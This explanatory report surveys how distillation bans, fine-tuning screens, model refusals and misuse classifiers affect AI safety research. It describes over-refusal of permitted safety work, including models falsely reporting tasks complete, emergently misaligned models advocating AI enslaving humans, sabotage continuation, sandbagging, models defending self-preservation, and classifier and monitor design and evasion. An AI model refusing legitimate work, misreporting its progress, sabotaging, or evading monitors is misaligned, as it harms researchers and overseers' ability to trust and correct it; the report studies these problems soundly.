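Anthropic's main public evidence for its ban dates from February 2026, when the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it said labs there went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

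Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. It said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through disguised third-party services.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic worries that distillation will spread abilities without safeguards, particularly for weapons and cyberattacks, and more so if the makers of a distilled model release its weights. It adds that distillation undermines US limits on chip exports by giving foreign labs another way to catch up. The safety risk is real when a student model learns advanced skills, whatever the commercial motive for the bans. The student may pick up some refusals from the model it was trained on, but a lab collecting coding answers has little reason to include refusals in its training data.

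Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It published no logs with the post, so outsiders can't check the counts. Interconnects says the claims have too little support to be fully believed, and that developers probably can't stop models from revealing their reasoning without making them less capable. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in material accompanying its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

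Even if every count is right, the description also fits some academic work. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to roughly 670 per account, about the size of the virology marking job described earlier. One of the tasks Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek was grading answers against a rubric, which is what the virologist wanted. A university lab with one grant and several scripts might also produce the shared payment methods and synchronised traffic that Anthropic noticed. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes because these, along with start-up programmes, were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

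### Distillation filters on Claude Fable 5

Until 2026, researchers could often ignore the output clauses because nothing in the product stopped them. According to the Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026), the model's new classifiers detect distillation attempts as well as biology and cybersecurity requests. A request flagged as a distillation attempt gets the same fallback or block as a biology request. The fallback model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8.

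A fallback to another model is especially damaging to a distillation study. If Fable 5 writes most of the training examples and Opus writes the rest, the student has two teachers, and the researcher can't attribute a trait to either one unless she has recorded which model wrote each example. If requests are blocked instead, the training data has gaps, which are unlikely to be random because the classifier blocks requests based on their content or pattern.

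There is no good public measure of how often this happens to researchers. The launch post, quoted by Interconnects, said that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. That figure averages over all users and subjects, so it would barely change even if the classifier blocked every academic distillation project. Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner, and promised to improve precision later. Harmless projects were therefore probably more likely to trigger the filters in the first months.

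Separate classifiers cover requests about building frontier language models, which a later section discusses.

### Whether researchers could have an exemption

A ban aimed at competitors doesn't need to cover most safety classifiers and monitors. A model that only returns a score can't hold a conversation or write malware, so there is little commercial or safety reason to prohibit its release. OpenAI could drop the no-distribution condition for classifiers built for safety research with little downside beyond some competition for its moderation service.

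Student models are harder to exempt. A university may have no commercial aim, but a rival can download the student it trained, or a dataset it published of a teacher's answers. The risk grows with the teacher's ability and the amount of text. A student trained to produce number lists is no use to a competitor, but one trained on a million solved programming tasks might be. An exemption would have to depend on what the student learns as well as who trains it.

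Policing by volume alone would fail to distinguish research from distillation attacks. Nief and colleagues generated 10,000 examples per dataset and normally repeated each experiment with six datasets, or 60,000 examples for one animal. The total for three animals is 180,000, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. They used open models, so no provider was monitoring the volume. The same study on Claude would show two of the three hallmarks that Anthropic gives for a distillation attack, a large volume in a narrow area and highly repetitive prompts. A reviewer could see in a few minutes that it lacked the third, content that is valuable for training a model.

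A workable exemption would probably start with the lab registering its project. The registration would name the institution, describe the prompts, set a limit on requests and state what the lab will release. The developer already sees the traffic and could compare it with the description. For student models, it could ask the lab to share weights only with other vetted researchers, which would limit replication but still allow some. These measures would not catch a dishonest lab that secretly trained a second model on the text, but that lab could collect only what its request limit allowed and could get far more through a reseller.

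The developer would still have to pay people to review applications, and some applicants would be fraudsters. Anthropic's commercial terms already let it approve exceptions, so it would need published criteria more than a new clause. Without published criteria, a researcher can ask the company and wait for an answer, or train on the outputs of an open-weight model instead. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, and anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning and token probabilities. The ban thus gives safety researchers a reason to work on DeepSeek's models, even though Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of breaking the ban, and their findings may not hold for Claude or GPT.

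## Building deliberately misaligned models through filtered fine-tuning services

OpenAI doesn't release the weights of GPT-4.1, so a researcher who wants to turn it into a model organism has to use the company's fine-tuning service. She uploads a file of example prompts and answers, OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on them, and she queries that copy through the API. OpenAI holds both the file and the finished model, so it can inspect either and reject the job.

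### How a service screens a job

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the GPT-4o period, describes two checks on fine-tuning jobs. Before training, Azure scans the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If any material exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, Azure holds simulated conversations with the new model and scores its replies in the same categories. If too many replies are harmful, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail either check, and customers can't change the thresholds.

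OpenAI's own service also has two checks. The first screens the training data. According to a rejection message that a customer quoted in the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a file can fail because too many examples violate the usage policies or because the file is an attempt to produce outputs that would. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the second check, which tests the trained model in 13 categories, including hate, propaganda, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI blocks a model that falls below the pass mark in any category and tells the customer which categories failed, so that she can improve her data and retrain. This helps customers whose models misbehave by accident, but a researcher who trained her model to misbehave would have to remove the behavior she wants to study.

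The two checks are more likely to catch some model organisms than others. None of OpenAI's 13 categories explicitly covers deception or sabotage, although one for advice that violates its policies could apply to many cases. The test is most likely to reject a model that is openly malicious in conversation.

OpenAI keeps checking fine-tuned models once they are in use, and an entire organisation can lose access after repeated policy violations, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. If OpenAI counted a misaligned model's answers as violations, a whole university could lose its accounts because of one laboratory's experiment.

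### Which models customers can still tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), so customers can't fine-tune any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model this way.

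Existing model organisms will disappear too. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. A model organism made on the last permitted day would last eight days, unless its owner could arrange dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team. OpenAI had scheduled an earlier shutdown, on 23 October 2026, for GPT-4.1 nano, the model that Cloud and colleagues trained to express a preference for owls.

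The closure also means that after January few customers, if any, will be able to use the fine-tuning exception to OpenAI's ban on training with outputs.

Anthropic has offered less. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), customers could fine-tune Claude only through Amazon's Bedrock service, and the model available, Claude 3 Haiku, was Anthropic's most compact. In mid-2026 it was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and only for a single region. By then customers could no longer start new tuning jobs on it, because Amazon doesn't accept them for models it classes as legacy. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* dates Claude 3 Haiku's legacy status in that region to 10 March 2026 and its retirement there to 10 September.

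Google is the exception to this trend. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced general availability of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. The announcement names only that model, and Google's newest models are in the Gemini 4 series. Customers can set the size of the add-on the service trains, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Nief and colleagues found that this size affected subliminal learning, so an outsider could test part of their explanation on a closed Google model if Google's policy and checks allowed the job.

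### Emergent misalignment

The best-known model organism made through a commercial service is a version of GPT-4o that Betley et al. fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user. They reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the model became broadly malicious. Betley, Warncke and colleagues extended the work in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

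The training file held 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests it had not seen. When the researchers asked about other topics, the model sometimes declared that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband, although the training file had mentioned none of this.

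To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled many answers. A separate GPT-4o model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original and about 50% for the tuned GPT-4.1. Because the researchers selected the questions, these percentages don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They also caution that their tests may not predict practical harm.

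Three comparison models helped narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure code, another was trained to comply with harmful requests, and the third was trained on the same insecure code, but in examples where the users asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of them became misaligned in the same way. Because the same code had such different effects when the user had asked for it, Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind its training answers.

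This design works only if every training job passes the screen. If a service accepted the secure code and rejected the insecure code, the researcher would have a harmless model and nothing to compare it with.

A second dataset contained lists of numbers instead of code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue the lists. They kept 14,927 sequences and removed the instruction from them. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on these sequences also gave malicious answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training data. Models fine-tuned on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment.

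All of these GPT experiments ran on OpenAI's service, and OpenAI gave the project credits through its Researcher Access Program. But the service couldn't support two other parts of the study, so the researchers used open-weight models from Alibaba for those.

To see when the misalignment appeared, they first trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and tested a saved version every ten steps. OpenAI saves a version only at the end of each full pass through the data, and keeps only the last three. The Qwen models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their coding before step 40 and in their alignment at around step 40, and both differences then grew. Stopping training early therefore didn't seem likely to preserve the coding behaviour while avoiding the misalignment.

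The other part needed a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Some researchers had suspected that emergent misalignment was a side effect of the way developers train assistants to behave well. The Qwen base model also became misaligned, which counts against that idea. It gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version, but it answered everything in code, and according to the paper, the line between insecure code and a misaligned answer was blurry.

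### Rejected jobs

Betley and colleagues don't mention OpenAI rejecting any of their fine-tuning jobs. Researchers tend to report the experiments that worked, so this is weak evidence about how often OpenAI rejects such jobs.

The complaints on OpenAI's forum come from ordinary customers. The one who quoted the data-check message had first run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer whose data was supposedly clean asked what had triggered the block and noted that many others had the same question. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a model trained to plan data analysis failed the second check, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify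 these accounts, but they suggest that its checks change over time and sometimes reject harmless work.

This delays customers and wastes their money. For researchers, it also makes results harder to replicate, because a second team could submit the published insecure-code file with the same settings and get a rejection instead of a model. Even if OpenAI had never tightened its checks, nobody outside the company would be able to repeat the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 experiments or examine the original models after the shutdown in January 2027.

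### Moving to open weights

A researcher who trains an open-weight model on her own or rented machines avoids the screen, because no company inspects the data or tests the result. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to change the model and pass it on if they include the licence and mark the files they changed, so she can publish the misaligned model itself for others to study. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, carry the same licence. The Gemma models that researchers used in 2025 came with Google's own terms, which forbid certain uses, as do Meta's terms for its Llama models.

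Researchers can also keep using open weights after a hosting service drops them. Amazon's mid-2026 list of models available for tuning included seven Llama models. By October, Amazon had either retired each of them or classed it as legacy, which ended new tuning jobs. Researchers who had downloaded the weights could continue tuning the models elsewhere, but they could not do this with Claude 3 Haiku because its weights were not public.

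Much of the later work on emergent misalignment has used open models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) found it in Qwen3-32B and in small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

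Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked why a fine-tuned model answers some questions badly and others well. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, as it read each test question. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but did not find a run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned. A commercial API doesn't return activations, so this research requires the weights. Open models are often the better choice for studying mechanisms, even when a closed model is available.

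### What doesn't carry over

Results from an open model may not show whether GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 would behave the same way. The insecure-code data produced misaligned answers about half the time in GPT-4.1, but less than 10% of the time in the Qwen model whose training the researchers tracked. A team with access only to Qwen might have dismissed the effect as minor. Turner and colleagues' datasets later produced rates of up to 40%, so a weak result on an open model can also mean that the training data was poorly suited to that model.

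Larger models also seem more susceptible. Betley and colleagues report that the rate rose with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma, and was higher in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. If the pattern continued, the newest closed models would be more susceptible than any in these studies. But developers have since changed how they train assistants, so the pattern might not hold, and outsiders can't run the experiment that would settle the question.

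Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Those open models have hundreds of billions of parameters and need several expensive servers to train, and researchers mostly build model organisms from much smaller ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came out in November 2024, and *Nature* published results from it in January 2026, so the practical gap was over a year. This may not matter much for a study of bad advice. It matters more for a study of whether a model could sabotage a software project without its overseers noticing, because a model has to be able to manage the project to sabotage it with much skill.

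### Exceptions for researchers

A researcher might ask a developer to waive the checks for a registered project. The main objection is that any exception gives people a route to a harmful model. Stanford HAI reported that a handful of training examples, costing less than a dollar, had undone the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. A tuned model keeps most of the original's abilities, so someone who stole the password to an exempted university account could get a frontier model without its refusals.

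The strength of this objection depends on which flaw the researcher wants. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models usually still refused explicit requests for harmful help, despite their malicious answers to innocent questions. The models trained to comply with harmful requests would be much more useful to a criminal, because they usually gave such help, though they rarely answered innocent questions maliciously. A developer could waive the tests for hateful or malicious answers and keep those for dangerous instructions, which would permit much of the work on emergent misalignment without providing a model that helps people make weapons.

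Because the developer holds the weights, it could also limit who queries the model, record every request and delete the model when the project ends. Nobody can do that with a misaligned Qwen model once its makers have published its weights. OpenAI would have to keep a tuning service running to offer such exceptions after January. Its own researchers don't depend on the public service. When Wang and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment at OpenAI, they could use a helpful-only version of o3-mini, and they found the effect stronger in such models than in safety-trained ones.

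## Models that refuse safety research tasks

A researcher who builds her model organism on open weights may still want Claude or GPT to write the test scenarios or the code that runs them. The model may refuse even if the usage policy allows this, because its developer trained it to refuse requests that resemble misuse.

### How the wording triggers a refusal

Developers teach models to refuse largely through examples of requests to decline and requests to answer. The model then has to apply that distinction to requests it hasn't seen, and it wrongly refuses many safety research requests.

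To test a model for deception, researchers have to write a situation in which lying would benefit it. A honeypot is a staged chance to misbehave, such as a file of passwords that a model could apparently copy unobserved, and editing one often means making it harder to recognise as staged. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, and one way to reduce it is to disguise the test. All three tasks involve deceiving the model under study, and a request for help with them could describe fraud if the word "model" were replaced with "customer".

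Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a user who asked for software that would rewrite benchmark questions "so the target model can't tell it's being evaluated". The software would strip out signs of testing, add a fake user history and vary the phrasing. Claude declined, saying that the aim was deceptive, that others could misuse the software, and that disguising the questions would undermine safety evaluations. Anthropic found the last reason confusing, since the task was meant to improve evaluations, and thought Claude should have helped.

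Anthropic also examined Claude's internal features, patterns of activity associated with particular concepts. Features for harmful, illegal and deceptive behaviour became active around the line about the target model, before Claude began its reply. Anthropic concluded that Claude had classed the request as harmful and wasn't inventing an excuse.

Explaining the purpose of a task can make a model more likely to refuse it. Anthropic found that the refusals often seemed to come from wording common in jailbreaks, such as a justification offered in advance or a lot of unnecessary detail about why the work is legitimate. The forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports a small experiment on two older Claude models and two Gemini 2.5 models. The models were given the harmless task of rewriting 100 harmful requests as safe ones, and the set was run three times. Adding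 the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals in some of the models.

### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated laboratory

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran into many such refusals while testing whether a model working inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

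The researchers simulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working as a research assistant inside Anthropic. To make the simulation realistic, they inspected the requests that the real Claude Code sends and copied its tools. They ran the simulation on Petri, an open-source program in which one model tests another. Sonnet 4.5, the evaluator, played the human researcher and made up the result of every command the tested model ran.

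Every task involved improving, changing or monitoring an AI model. Some had a safety-related goal, such as making a model less likely to report users to the authorities by mistake, reducing its self-preservation, or changing its views on an issue. Others had ordinary goals, such as improving a model's mathematics or reducing its errors in using tools. The tested model might have to write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitor for customer traffic. Souly and colleagues also varied whether the tested model was asked to change itself or another model, and whether it worked alone or with a user.

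Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused often, and much more often when the goal was safety-related. Opus 4.1 refused far less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Refusal rates varied between individual goals and methods without a clear pattern. Overall, they were the same whether or not the tested model would be changed, which is evidence against self-protection as the main cause. Reasoning before answering slightly reduced refusals in Opus 4.5 but had little effect on Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 sometimes considered refusing in its reasoning, then decided that it was overthinking the wider implications and should do the task.

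The models gave several reasons for refusing. Sometimes they objected to the research itself, arguing, for example, that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances or that models should be able to blow the whistle. When the task involved changing the tested model, they sometimes answered that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training without human approval. They also called some tasks too broad, and offered recommendations but left changes to production models to Anthropic's staff. Not all of these refusals were mistakes, since a company might well want an AI agent to ask for approval before it changes a production model.

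The test caused some refusals of ordinary tasks. The evaluator had an instruction to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a harmless task into a troubling one. For example, a task about improving mathematics became one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework instead of giving teaching advice. Removing the instruction reduced refusals in Sonnet 4.5 but slightly increased them in Opus 4.5, so the instruction doesn't explain all the refusals.

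The results don't show how often these models refuse safety work in general. Souly and colleagues chose the safety-related goals after seeing what had provoked unusual behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5. They didn't choose any to provoke GPT-5, so its better result may partly reflect the choice of tasks.

Two refusals occurred in the institute's everyday work. In a chat window, Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text that described the test scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. In the other case, a researcher asked Claude Code to edit transcripts automatically so that models would report being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. The pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with the file. Souly and colleagues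 call such cases rare, but researchers would not expect to have to justify a task as routine as reformatting text.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later round with 297 scenarios, in which the models worked through whole tasks alone. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic gave only to selected users. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview almost never refused. Neither round found a model starting sabotage unprompted, though Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way in 7% of cases.

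All the models in the later round could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the near-zero rate may not fully hold in ordinary work. Still, the drop is large, and Anthropic's own tests show a similar one.

### Anthropic's measure

Anthropic began measuring these refusals after the institute reported them. None of its employees had reported that refusals hindered their work with Claude Code, beyond an occasional small change to a prompt. They may have given more context in their requests, or reworded them without reporting the refusals. The company learned of the problem from an outside tester that had direct contact with the company, which most university researchers don't have.

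The test consists of single-turn requests (one message and one reply) in which a user asks for help with code for a safety project and describes their background and the larger project. The Claude 4.5 models refused about 60% of the requests, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Anthropic hoped to reduce the rate further.

Anthropic kept the measure in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, and also reported a substantial drop in excessive refusals overall. In June, it compared Claude Fable 5 with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer filters and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate it had measured. Fable 5 refused slightly more often, but still less often than every older model. If the test stayed the same, both rates would be below 14%.

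Anthropic doesn't explain the small difference between the two. Fable 5's extra classifiers are a likely cause because the weights are identical, but the difference could also be chance. If the classifiers are responsible, they rarely interfere with short coding requests that have a clear safety purpose. This is little evidence of how often they interfere with virology tests or cyberattack evaluations, where they are more likely to trigger.

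The measure has since become harder to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, both have a section on "inappropriate uncooperative behavior", a broader heading that doesn't single out safety research. Neither has a separate section for the measure.

No other developer is known to publish a comparable figure. The closest equivalent for an OpenAI model is the institute's result for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. A researcher choosing between Claude, GPT and Gemini as an assistant therefore can't look up which one refuses safety work least often.

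### What one message can't show

Real research projects can run for hours, and an agent may accept a task, start work and refuse only when it opens a file of deceptive scenarios. A single-turn test would miss this refusal. It also leaves out work other than coding, such as the text formatting that Sonnet 4.5 declined in a chat window.

A single-turn test also does not show how firmly a model refuses. In the institute's test of models working alone, the models had a tool for reporting that a task was complete. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often used it without attempting the task. The program then sent automatic reminders to continue, and after two or three of these the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did it. A single-turn test would count these cases the same as refusals that no explanation could change.

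Anthropic also wrote both the test and the training meant to improve the result, so the test prompts may resemble the training data more closely than an unfamiliar researcher's requests would. The institute's later round helps here because it used long tasks that Anthropic didn't write.

### The cost of refusing less

Training a model to help anyone who mentions safety research would be risky, because the model can't check the claim, and software that hides a test from a model might also help someone hide an attack from a monitor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, and also cooperates somewhat more with misuse. This shows the risk in a model that is easily persuaded, although the finding isn't about safety research.

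Opus 4.6 refused far less safety research than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic found that its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as Opus 4.5's. At least some of the earlier refusals therefore seem to have added little safety. Anthropic's finding that many of them were fairly easy to avoid by rewording the prompt also suggests this, since a determined attacker would have tried rewording too.

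### How refusals distort a score

When the model is the object of study, a refusal can also corrupt the result. Suppose a model can solve a share *c* of the tasks in a test but refuses a share *r* of them at random. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, then:

score = *c* × (1 − *r*)

A model that can solve 60% of the tasks but refuses 30% of them scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42%. An evaluator who knows the refusal rate can recover the 60% figure by dividing the score by the share of tasks attempted (0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6).

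The correction works only if refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Models refuse tasks because of their content, and the tasks that look most dangerous may also be the hardest or the easiest. If a model solves 42 of 100 tasks, fails 28 and refuses 30, it might have been able to solve all of the refused tasks or none of them, so the evaluator knows only that it can solve between 42% and 72% of the full set.

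Changes in refusal rates can also look like changes in ability. If two models could each solve 60% of a set of safety-coding tasks, but randomly refused 60% and 14% of the tasks respectively, the first would score 24% and the second about 52%, even though they were equally capable. Those refusal rates are roughly what Anthropic reported for the Claude 4.5 models and Opus 4.6.

Counting refusals as failures in a dangerous-capability test makes the model look safer than it is. Refusals can also make a model look better in a test of honesty or sabotage, because a model that declines to start a task can't cheat on it. Evaluators therefore need to report refusals separately from successes and failures.

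### What evaluators do about it

The simplest way to handle a refusal is to ask again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of refusal, the chance of three refusals in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if the model refuses the same 30% of tasks every time, repetition doesn't help. The evaluator should repeat only the refused attempts, since retrying failed tasks would raise the score by giving the model more chances to succeed.

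Rewording the request or explaining its purpose often works better, but it makes results harder to compare. Two teams that word the same task differently may get different refusal rates and therefore different scores, so they need to publish their prompts.

Petri lets the evaluator rewind a conversation after a refusal and try another approach, so one task can have several branches. If the model refuses in the first of two branches and complies in the second, the refusal rate for that task is 0% if only the last branch counts, 100% if a refusal in any branch counts, and 50% if the branches are averaged. Souly and colleagues keep these three measures separate because the result depends partly on which one is used.

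Developers can also test a helpful-only model. Anthropic used one for some of its biology tests because refusals had lowered the ordinary version's scores, but the helpful-only model still showed some reluctance. Anthropic had another model scan 2,440 transcripts from tests of biology, cyberattack and AI research skills, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Researchers read the nine transcripts it flagged. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then did the task. In two others, its reasoning showed some reluctance to try hard at designing DNA orders that would evade safety screening. Anthropic wasn't sure whether this reluctance made the answers worse.

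### Refusal or inability

An apology is easy to count as a refusal, but other refusals are harder to detect. When a model reports a task as complete without attempting it, a marking program finds no working answer and records a failure rather than a refusal. In the institute's simulation, an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the model couldn't do the work, although it sometimes did after a few reminders. A deliberately shallow answer is even harder to identify, because a weak model might write the same thing.

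Evaluators also worry about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, for instance to avoid the extra safeguards a high score would bring. They can't tell from a low score alone whether the model sandbagged, quietly refused or lacked the skill. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals which it was, as it did in Anthropic's review. Souly and colleagues could see the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. A researcher who can't see the reasoning may have only the failed task to go on.

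## False alarms from biology and cybersecurity classifiers

A misuse classifier scores text and either allows or blocks it, so a researcher can't get past it by arguing, as she sometimes can when a model refuses her request. Most customers rarely notice these filters, but people who work on viruses or software attacks may trigger them throughout the day.

### How a developer builds a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for training a classifier. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what the classifier should catch and what it should allow. A language model then writes many example requests and answers, some that break the rules and some that don't. Anthropic translates some of these and rewrites others as jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a forbidden subject in unfamiliar wording.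 It then trains the classifier on the examples to score how likely a text is to break the rules. Anthropic uses synthetic examples because real requests for help with a bioweapon are rare, and it can generate new examples whenever the rules change.

The developer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Suppose a harmful request that gets through costs M and a harmless request that gets blocked costs B. If the classifier puts the probability of harm at *p*, blocking is the better choice when

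*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × B, or *p* > B / (B + M)

If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That includes a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

In Sharma and colleagues' tests, classifiers reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

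Newer systems often work in two stages to save computing power. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in Claude Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and output. The second model can correct many of the probe's false alarms. If the probe flags 5% of harmless requests and the second model wrongly confirms a tenth of those, the system wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. Adding the second model also means missing a few more attacks. If the probe catches 98% of harmful requests and the second model confirms 97% of those, the system catches about 95%.

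### What the safety margin blocks

Anthropic divides biology content into four bands: clearly harmless, very probably harmless, dual-use and clearly harmful. Its classifier is meant to block the last two, with a safety margin that also covers some of the very probably harmless band. A margin makes sense because classifiers can't place every request precisely and attackers will try to make dangerous requests look harmless.

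Anthropic counts only some of these blocks as mistakes. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block a virologist's question about growing a virus even if the question is innocent, so that block isn't a false positive by this definition, though the virologist would call it one. Her work may be blocked as often as before even when Anthropic announces a large drop in false positives.

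### Why most alarms are false

Two measures describe a classifier's mistakes, and they can differ enormously:

false positive rate = harmless requests flagged / all harmless requests

precision = harmful requests flagged / all requests flagged

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier detects 95% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.5%. In a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 / 5,095, or just under 2%, so about 98% of the alarms are false.

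The filter stops nearly all harmful requests and lets 99.5% of harmless ones through, but an alarm is still very weak evidence that the person who triggered it meant harm. For half the alarms to be genuine, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

### Researchers who work near the line

A classifier's average false positive rate is a poor estimate of the rate a biosecurity researcher faces. Suppose 99% of harmless requests are about everyday topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, and the classifier flags 0.1% of them. The other 1% are about viruses or toxins, and it flags 40% of those. The overall rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 0.5%, the same as in the earlier example. A researcher who asks only about viruses would face a rate of 40%, which is 80 times the average.

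The same applies to per-session figures. Suppose 2% of sessions involve biology, and 90% of those trigger a filter, compared with 1% of other sessions. Then 2.8% of all sessions trigger the filter, and a developer could truthfully report that fewer than 5% do.

False alarms disrupt long agent runs more than single questions because an agent may call the model hundreds of times for one task. If each call has an independent probability *f* of a false alarm, a run of *n* calls finishes unflagged with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 200-call run, that probability is 13% if *f* is 1% and 82% if *f* is 0.1%.

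In practice, alarms are not independent. A virology paper that stays in an agent's context can set off the classifier on call after call, while a run about tax law may never set it off. Because alarms cluster, fewer runs are affected than the formula predicts for a given average rate, but the same few researchers get flagged repeatedly.

Text unrelated to a filter's subject can still trigger it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had filters only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that git commit hashes, the strings of characters that identify saved versions of code, can trigger them. Other encoded data and long, complicated standing instructions can too, because all of these resemble attempts to hide a forbidden request. A safety researcher's test scenario may well include such instructions, and a coding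 agent can hardly avoid commit hashes.

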